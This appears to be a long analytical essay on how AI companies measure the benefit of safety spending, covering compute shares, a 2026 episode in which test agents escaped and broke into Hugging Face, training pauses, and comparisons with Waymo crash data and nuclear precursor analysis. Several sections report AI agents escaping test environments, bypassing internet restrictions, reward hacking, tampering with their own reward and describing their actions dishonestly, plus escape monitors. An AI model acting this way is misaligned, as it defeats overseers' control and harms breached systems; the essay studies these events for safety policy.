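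Dean and Larsen illustrate their accounts with two imaginary disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has deliberately slowed down. In the table, capability work includes the small amount of customer use that the company later trains on, and safeguards are the programs that check for misuse.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
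| Capability work | 66% | 20% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At full speed, 68 percent of compute goes to research, including 4 percent for research that doesn't add to capabilities. That is 6 percent of research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. After the slowdown, research gets 30 percent of compute, and the part that doesn't add to capabilities gets 11 percent, or 37 percent of research compute. Its share of research rises sixfold, but its compute less than triples, and most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. A company could therefore slow down a great deal and still have more to sell, at least until a competitor released a better model.

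On their blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability work to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They call this estimate rough and say that a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use the time to set up a more durable policy.

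### What a share can show

An audited share would let outsiders check a promise like OpenAI's. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that audited accounts would let companies credibly show how much compute they use for AI research. A company afraid of falling behind might agree to limit its capability research if it could see its competitors doing the same.

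But giving safety a larger share of compute may not make anything safer. If a safety team finds a way to run its experiments on half the compute, and capability researchers use the freed chips, safety's share falls from 6 percent to 3 percent, although the team learns just as much. If the team repeats every experiment on a model ten times the size and learns nothing new, its share rises. The share also doesn't show whether the researchers are working on the most important problem or on one that nobody needs to solve.

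Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* avoids this problem by listing goals with dates instead of shares of compute or money. One goal was to get better at attacking Anthropic's own defences to find their weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system for this and tested it on the filters that keep Claude from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system's results with those of outsiders who had tried to get past the same filters for a reward. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the reward programme had taken weeks or months.

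Readers can learn much more about the project from this result than they could from its compute bill. They still can't tell how many attacks the better filters will prevent, and Anthropic chose both the goal and the test.

The roadmap also describes a check that Anthropic stopped running routinely. The company had examined a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. This differs from the preparedness paradox because Anthropic could compare the check with other reviews that covered the same ground. Dropping the check was probably sensible, but a company required to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety would have had a reason to continue it.

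A required share also gives a company a reason to relabel its work. The imaginary company with 6 percent pure safety work and 10 percent mixed work would have to move 19 percent of its research compute to reach a target of 25 percent. If it could count the mixed work as safety, it would have to move only 9 percent. It could also count some of its ordinary research by finding a safety benefit in it, which is rarely difficult, since a more capable model often follows instructions better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that a target for the share of compute may reduce the amount of careful safety research that nobody can measure.

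A strict definition like Westover and Sheffield's makes relabelling harder, but it can discourage useful work. Some of the best safety research may also make models more capable. A company with a limited allowance for capability research would have to take the compute for such research from the teams building its next product.

Nobody can say whether 6 percent is too little without knowing what another percentage point would achieve. But Anthropic's statements suggest that better measurement alone would not change the figure much. The company expects its three measurements to shift if AI companies coordinate on slowing down, with less of the compute presumably going to capability research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the public filing that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.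 If so, competition limits the share at least as much as ignorance of the benefits does.

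## How the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 moved money and staff

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also broke into four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back a model and moved staff and compute to safety work.

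Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security and related work three months before the breach, so this is not a simple case of visible harm prompting spending that invisible prevention could not.

### What the companies moved

Most of the dates and amounts in the table come from the companies. On 18 August, OpenAI described its first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the latest changes in a 30 November essay, which Mathur summarises in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Constantin gives the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers events at OpenAI that autumn.

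Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

| When (2026) | Company | Change | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April to early summer | Anthropic | Product engineers move to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 people |
| April | Anthropic | Freeze on changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month |
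| By 18 August | OpenAI | Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks (largest planned run held for longer) |
| August | OpenAI | New monitoring of its models | About 20% more compute for the work covered |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Compute moves to safety | 5 to 10% |
| September to November | OpenAI | Pause in training its most capable models | Ended shortly before 17 November |
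| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | More staff move to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Over 100, after dozens earlier |

OpenAI's Mark Chen gave the 5 to 10 percent figure to MIT Technology Review. Much of that compute could go to monitoring rather than research. If the monitored work uses between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute, and monitoring adds 20 percent to that, monitoring alone would take 5 to 10 percent of the company's compute. In an August interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman had said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to both alignment research and monitoring.

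Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the safety tests that led to the cancellation included tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was also unhappy with how the model described its actions to users.

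### Was it the breach?

OpenAI's summer measures were mostly a response to the breach. The company says that immediately afterward it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code. Its September pause in training followed another incident. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

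Before the breach, companies had not been moving money towards outside testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers said companies now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often shared a single connection to the model, with capped use, and the compute for larger tests was becoming too expensive.

Anthropic's spring measures are harder to attribute to an accident. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was good enough to attract well-funded thieves, and its staff were using far more autonomous agents than before. Anthropic moved the 150 engineers, took researchers off training and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done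 so by early summer.

Anthropic first disclosed the transfer on 31 August, in a post about its response to the summer's incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* therefore reported that the company "is seconding" 150 engineers, as if this were a new measure. After an accident, a company has a strong reason to list everything it was already doing. Precautions from months earlier then look like responses to the accident, and outsiders overestimate how much of the spending it caused.

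The spring measures were at least partly a response to faults that Anthropic's managers had already seen, though these were small, internal and had hurt nobody. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. The company also found that it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them.

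Amodei says that no incident prompted the November delay either. That may be true of the decision itself, but the summer's events had probably changed what the company considered safe enough. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, and in its August post it wrote that these incidents made better security more urgent than it had believed.

An incident doesn't always slow a company down. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two weeks later, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies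 in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, so for four months the public could not pressure Google over the break-ins.

Anthropic measured safety's share of its research compute at 6 percent in the week that ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach. If Anthropic repeated the measurement with the same definitions, it could see how much the share had risen since then, but not why.

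### Staff, investigators and shareholders

OpenAI's staff gave it another reason to slow down. By mid-August, its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams had all left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. That summer, many employees and some senior leaders at Anthropic signed an open letter calling for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development.

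Researchers who threaten to leave partly solve the measurement problem for a manager. She can't see the disaster that a precaution would prevent, but she would notice if the researchers left, and she knows what replacing them would cost. This only works if the researchers are right about the danger and hard to replace.

The companies were also worried about what they saw in their unreleased models. Altman said in August that these showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that his own worry began with research results from mid-2023, which convinced him he would live to see machines much smarter than people. By November, employees of both companies were telling Axios that some new models had become harder to control and might never be released, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).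 These worries might have led to delays even without the breach, though perhaps not within days.

The influence of investigations is harder to judge. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had started looking into the companies before OpenAI disclosed the breach, but an official confirmed the inquiry only on 30 September. A Senate investigation of the breach opened in September, too late to have caused the August pause. OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington. The timing was convenient, but the failed tests were enough reason to cancel the model.

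Critics suspect that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings gave them a motive to look responsible. Both companies filed for offerings in June. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that they also called for a global slowdown and released new flagship models in the same fortnight. Amodei had said earlier in the year that a slower pace would be safer but that Anthropic could not slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. Before the breach, the companies could therefore talk about a slowdown without giving up much.

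But if caution helped sell shares, Anthropic's prospectus should have advertised it. Mowshowitz read the prospectus and found that it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. It had told Axios about the training delay by 24 November, and Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, too late to attract anyone who bought in the offering. A company that expected investors to dislike a delay would also have had reason to wait until after the listing to disclose it, so the dates don't settle Anthropic's motive.

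Altman said that OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because shareholders might press it to put their expectations ahead of safety (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*). OpenAI has since put off its listing until next year. It may also have had financial reasons, but it would be odd for a company to postpone a listing it hoped to profit from.

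Anthropic's measures have not won over all of its critics. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies who helped build it. Amodei also wants laws that would make other developers assess risks before training and submit to testing. Such laws would benefit Anthropic commercially by reducing the competitive disadvantage of its own caution, but a company should also want them if it sincerely believes that no developer can slow down alone without falling behind.

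### The cost of a delay and the missing benefit

Both companies can say a good deal about what they lost through the delays. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up half its lead. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that slowing down has also unsettled some startup customers.

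Even an outsider can roughly estimate the sales lost to the delay. Anthropic took in about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026. If its next model would raise revenue by a fifth and now arrives six weeks later, Anthropic loses about $750 million in sales. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). It may also be higher, since he says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Anthropic's finance department can improve the estimate once the model is on sale.

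If the new model causes no harm, nobody will be able to measure how much the delay helped. Managers will remember the lost sales when somebody proposes the next delay. After a few years without a disaster, the people who argued for the delays of 2026 could seem to have overreacted. Voters similarly reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly better case because OpenAI has test results that show what was wrong with it. The delay was short, since customers had a newer model by 17 November, at most about seven weeks after they would have received Astra. But nobody knows how many users an agent that exceeded its instructions would have harmed, or how badly.

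Anthropic came closer to measuring a benefit. During its April freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the reinforcement learning tasks it was using for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and it put them back only after repairs. To see what such flaws can do, it later trained a large model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then put the model through simulated security incidents, some based on the summer's real ones.

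The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, all of them simulated. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all behaved better. Anthropic suspects that the repairs it made in the spring may have prevented more serious incidents.

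This experiment includes a version of the model without the precaution, a comparison that is usually missing when measuring prevention. But it probably overstates the effect of the repairs. Anthropic chose all 80 tasks because they were open to cheating, while an ordinary training run without the repairs would have mixed such tasks with many sound ones. The experiment also took place in simulations, and Anthropic was evaluating its own work. A fairer test would be to train one model on the task mix from before April and another on the repaired mix.

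### Preparing for the last accident

Many of the measures taken after the breach were meant to prevent a repeat. Anthropic built a program that detects when a model tries to escape from a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest security tests into stronger isolation and asked outside testers to check before every test that the model had no way out. OpenAI expanded its monitoring.

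In the spring, Anthropic had blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters and reduced the number of accounts with access to its models. But the three break-ins it reported in July happened on an outside tester's system, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The company admits that its earlier work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". The incidents therefore gave it useful information about where to spend.

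A company can reasonably spend more on a danger after it has caused harm, but it can easily go too far. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, with 50 working on escaping agents and 50 on biological misuse. Each danger would cause one unit of expected harm a year if nobody worked on it, and every ten people halve what remains, so the expected harm from each is 1/32. After a breach, the company decides that escapes are three times as dangerous as it had thought, which raises its estimate of the total to 4/32, or 0.125. Its best response is to move about eight people from biological misuse to escapes, which lowers the total to about 0.108. If it moves forty, the total rises to about 0.51, four times what it would be if the company moved nobody.

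The companies do not seem to have made that mistake in its simplest form. Anthropic moved staff mainly from products, pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run its models, so its work on other dangers may not have lost anyone. But that work may have received too few of the new staff. Checking this would require knowing how each company divided its safety staff among types of harm before and after July.

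Some of the new work is meant to prevent harm that the companies have not reported suffering. Anthropic is setting up restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal its models, although Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. The company will also assess whether major new algorithms are safe, and whether people can monitor them, before using them in training.

Security work can attract this kind of money more easily than most other safety work because engineers can count the faults they repair. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs will prevent, but managers can still cite it. Research on whether a future model might deceive its makers produces no similar count, so a company could easily favour security even if no accident had drawn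 attention to it.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the nuclear and aviation industries, which the former OpenAI employee Robinson holds up as models, learned much of what they know from hundreds of accidents that killed thousands of people. Each accident was small enough for the industry to survive and study. Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more damage than any single nuclear meltdown, so companies can't wait for one before deciding where to put their staff. They would have to act on weaker evidence, such as simulations and small faults in training, as Anthropic did in April.

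## Self-driving cars: avoided harm that can be counted

AI also drives taxis, and researchers can estimate how many crashes those taxis have avoided. Ten years ago this looked almost hopeless. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the US research institute RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, and C is the confidence required, the fleet has to drive

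n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without killing anyone. This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of company-years. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. Suppose that they really cause 20 percent fewer deaths, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. For 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power, Kalra and Paddock calculate

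n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.872 × 10⁻⁸)]² ≈ 11 billion miles

which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20 percent improvement in injuries takes only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test driving alone, before selling the cars, that they would kill fewer people.

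The fleets have grown since then. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. The reduction in injuries was also much larger than 20 percent, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

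### How Waymo gets to 841 crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77. Waymo says this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance, about 183 instead of 1,024, a reduction of 82 percent. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

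Chance could have made Waymo's count somewhat higher or lower. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 79 to 85 percent. Waymo had 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the expected 58. Because there were so few of these crashes, the interval is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent.

The human crash rate comes from state police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3, but a taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of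 5.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo's crash rate includes every crash involving one of its cars, even when another driver hits it, so the human rate has to count every vehicle in a crash too. Dividing the number of crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

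The table shows the main types of injury crash over the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
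| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A manager can use such a table to decide where to spend money. Even perfect driving at intersections would have prevented only 15 more injury crashes, while rear-end collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Many of these rear-end collisions are probably hard for Waymo to prevent, because a human driver ran into its car.

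Waymo's researchers have published their method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of their comparisons of automated driving systems (ADS). The first showed 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The overall reduction has hardly changed as the distance has grown.

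### Objections to the comparison

Waymo produced these figures itself and has an obvious interest in them. But anyone can check its list of crashes against federal records, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of the crashes to the police. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that 64 of the crashes in that 22 percent involved driverless Waymo cars.

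That gave Waymo a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Because this estimate is based on only 64 crashes, the plausible range is about 59 to 75 percent. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40 percent less often, which fits the high number of rear-end collisions in the table. The study is not fully independent, since the mileage data still came from Waymo.

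The two comparisons disagree widely about San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The gap is even wider in Austin, where IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The studies count different crashes, and IIHS used the human rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The human rate in San Francisco matters a lot for the total, because about 500 of the 841 avoided crashes are in that area, where Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 per million miles. If the true rate were half that, the total would fall to about 565.

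Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. It assumes that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent and the number avoided about 510. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it still finds 82 percent fewer of those. The figure for serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so its count may be too low. Three more serious crashes would double that count, though the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

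Some critics think Waymo is held to too low a standard, because the average human driver may be tired, drunk or in an old car. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they say the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. It also cites a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of 2018 to 2021 models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

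The figure of 841 also assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving. Some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. If a third of the miles replaced no human driving, human drivers would have had about 683 crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would have avoided about 500. Waymo would cause more injury crashes than it prevented only if it drove more than five miles for every human mile it replaced.

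Deaths remain too rare to compare. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The simulated software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

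The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini points this out in an exchange with Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers. But Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. It combines all versions in one total because separate totals would be too small to show much. A dangerous new version could therefore go unnoticed in the average for some time.

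Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a collision. A taxi that blocks a street for an hour without hitting anything does not appear in Waymo's table. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams.

### What the method needs

Waymo's estimate depends on four conditions: harm that happens often, a known amount of activity (exposure), a comparison group and compulsory reporting.

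**Frequent harm.** Waymo estimates that human drivers have an injury crash every 265,000 miles. Everyday misuse of chatbots, such as writing scam messages, is also common enough to meet this condition. If one user in 100,000 did it each week, a chatbot with 800 million weekly users would have 8,000 cases a week. An AI catastrophe does not meet the condition.

Collision counts are easier to interpret when the number of miles driven is known. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars had 797 collisions in six months under a federal rule that counts any physical contact. At Waymo's present pace, that is about eight per million miles. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of recorded self-driving incidents had barely changed while the rate per mile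 seemed to fall, though neither trend was statistically clear. Its mileage data were also incomplete, because they covered only California while the incidents came from several places.

A chatbot company knows how many conversations its users have, so it meets this condition internally, but outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. For a catastrophe, one could count company-years or the hours that AI agents run, but nobody knows which measure tracks the danger. The risk of driving a mile stays about the same from one month to the next, but a year with a much more capable model may be many times riskier than the year before.

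Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of the millions of people who drive on the same streets. Chatbot misuse allows only a partial comparison. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare how often the chatbot helps with scams in each half. That would not show how much money the safeguard saved, because a scammer whom one chatbot refuses can try another or write the message himself. A crash that Waymo avoids doesn't happen to another car instead. For a catastrophe there is no comparison group, because every company's AI operates in the same world.

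Since 2021 the US road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It does not require them to report mileage, which is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors Cruise and Zoox. OpenAI voluntarily published its estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress, and a scam victim can't report which chatbot wrote the message. Everyone would notice a catastrophe even if no rule required companies to report it, but they might need such a rule to find out what had caused it.

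### Whether a safety record helps a business

Waymo treats its record as an asset. In September 2026, it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person per crash. It had earlier said it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, but Waymo can still cite the number to a city council. It plans to expand to Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, and El Español suggests that good data could make permits easier to get.

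Insurers can also use the figures. Waymo has hired Allianz Partners to handle insurance, claims and safety research for its European expansion, beginning with London and Munich. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's published mileage to demonstrate a way to set premiums when driverless cars move into new conditions. If a good record leads to lower premiums, Waymo's finance department can compare the savings with the cost of the safety work.

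Despite this record, Infobae reports that some of the largest US cities are still reluctant to let Waymo operate because they worry about disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs. Fewer crashes would not resolve either concern. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) he warns that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Publishing mileage is also voluntary, so a company with a bad record can withhold it.

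Waymo would have had a strong reason to avoid crashes even if nobody had calculated a human benchmark. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. The public knew which company's car was involved in each crash. Fear of a similar crash may explain as much of Waymo's safety spending as its statistics do, although the statistics help the company decide what to spend the money on.

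## Near misses as evidence, from nuclear reactors to AI incident reports

Accidents at nuclear reactors are too rare for the kind of comparison Waymo makes. Between 1969 and 2023, only one accident damaged the core (the part that holds the fuel) of a commercial US reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies events in which nothing went badly wrong and estimates how likely each was to end in core damage.

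The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains why the agency began studying precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if more things had failed. A 1975 study had estimated the risk of reactor accidents, and in 1978 a committee that reviewed it recommended drawing more on events at real plants. An inquiry into Three Mile Island came to a similar conclusion, and the NRC set up the precursor programme in response.

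### From a fault to a probability

US nuclear plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A contractor reads the reports and discards about 85 percent of them. For most of the rest, an analyst uses a model of the plant that includes the ways its core could be damaged and how often its equipment and crew fail. She marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculates the chance of core damage.

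Suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's electricity and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. Two barriers remain: the other generator, which fails 2 percent of the time, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without electricity, which fails 1 percent of the time. The core suffers damage only if both fail, so the chance is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. A real model adds up many such sequences.

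Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If whatever stops the second generator also raises the pump's failure rate to 10 percent, the chance that both fail is 2 in 1,000, ten times as high.

The same calculation can show how much a precaution reduced the risk. Without the pump, the storm would have had a 2 in 100 chance of damaging the core, so the pump lowered the chance by 1.98 percentage points. That reduction is an estimate of the harm averted, even if the pump never ran that day. But it is measured in damaged cores, so someone would still have to work out how many people a damaged core would hurt.

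Many faults come to light only in tests, when no emergency has occurred. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose that a generator was broken for three months, in which the plant had a 1 percent chance of losing its electricity supply. After a power cut, the chance of core damage would have been 0.0002 with the broken generator but only 0.000004 (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01) if it had worked as usual. The increase is

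0.01 × (0.0002 − 0.000004) ≈ 0.000002

or 2 in a million.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its probability is at least 1 in a million, although the threshold is higher at some plants for events that begin with a shutdown. The NRC calls a precursor important if the probability is at least 1 in 10,000 and significant if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress.

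An event's estimated risk can differ a lot from how serious it looks. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chance of core damage was 6 in a million, too low to count as a precursor at that plant. The failure of an emergency generator at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee was less dramatic, but the estimate was higher, at 10 in a million for one of the two reactors.

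The plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis. The owner may argue that the crew had another way to cool the core, but must show that the procedure existed at the time and that the operators had trained for it. The owner can't lower the risk estimate just by arguing that the crew would have improvised.

### Fifty-seven close calls

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors since 1969. Adding up their probabilities of core damage gives the expected number of damaged cores from these events.

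| Years | Significant precursors | Expected number of damaged cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000–2023 | 1 | 0.01 |

The estimated chances of core damage for the 57 events add up to about 1.06. None of these events damaged a core, but the list excludes Three Mile Island because it was an actual accident, and its core was damaged. One accident is roughly what the estimates imply, though a single accident is a weak test of them. Two events make up 0.7 of the total. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 (a 40 percent chance of core damage), and an instrument failed at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 (30 percent).

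The decline since 1980 is large, but some of it may come from changes in method. The NRC used simpler calculations until 1992, which may have exaggerated the risk of some earlier events, but its early screening also discarded some faults that would now count as precursors. The NRC concludes that reactors have become much safer, but that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement.

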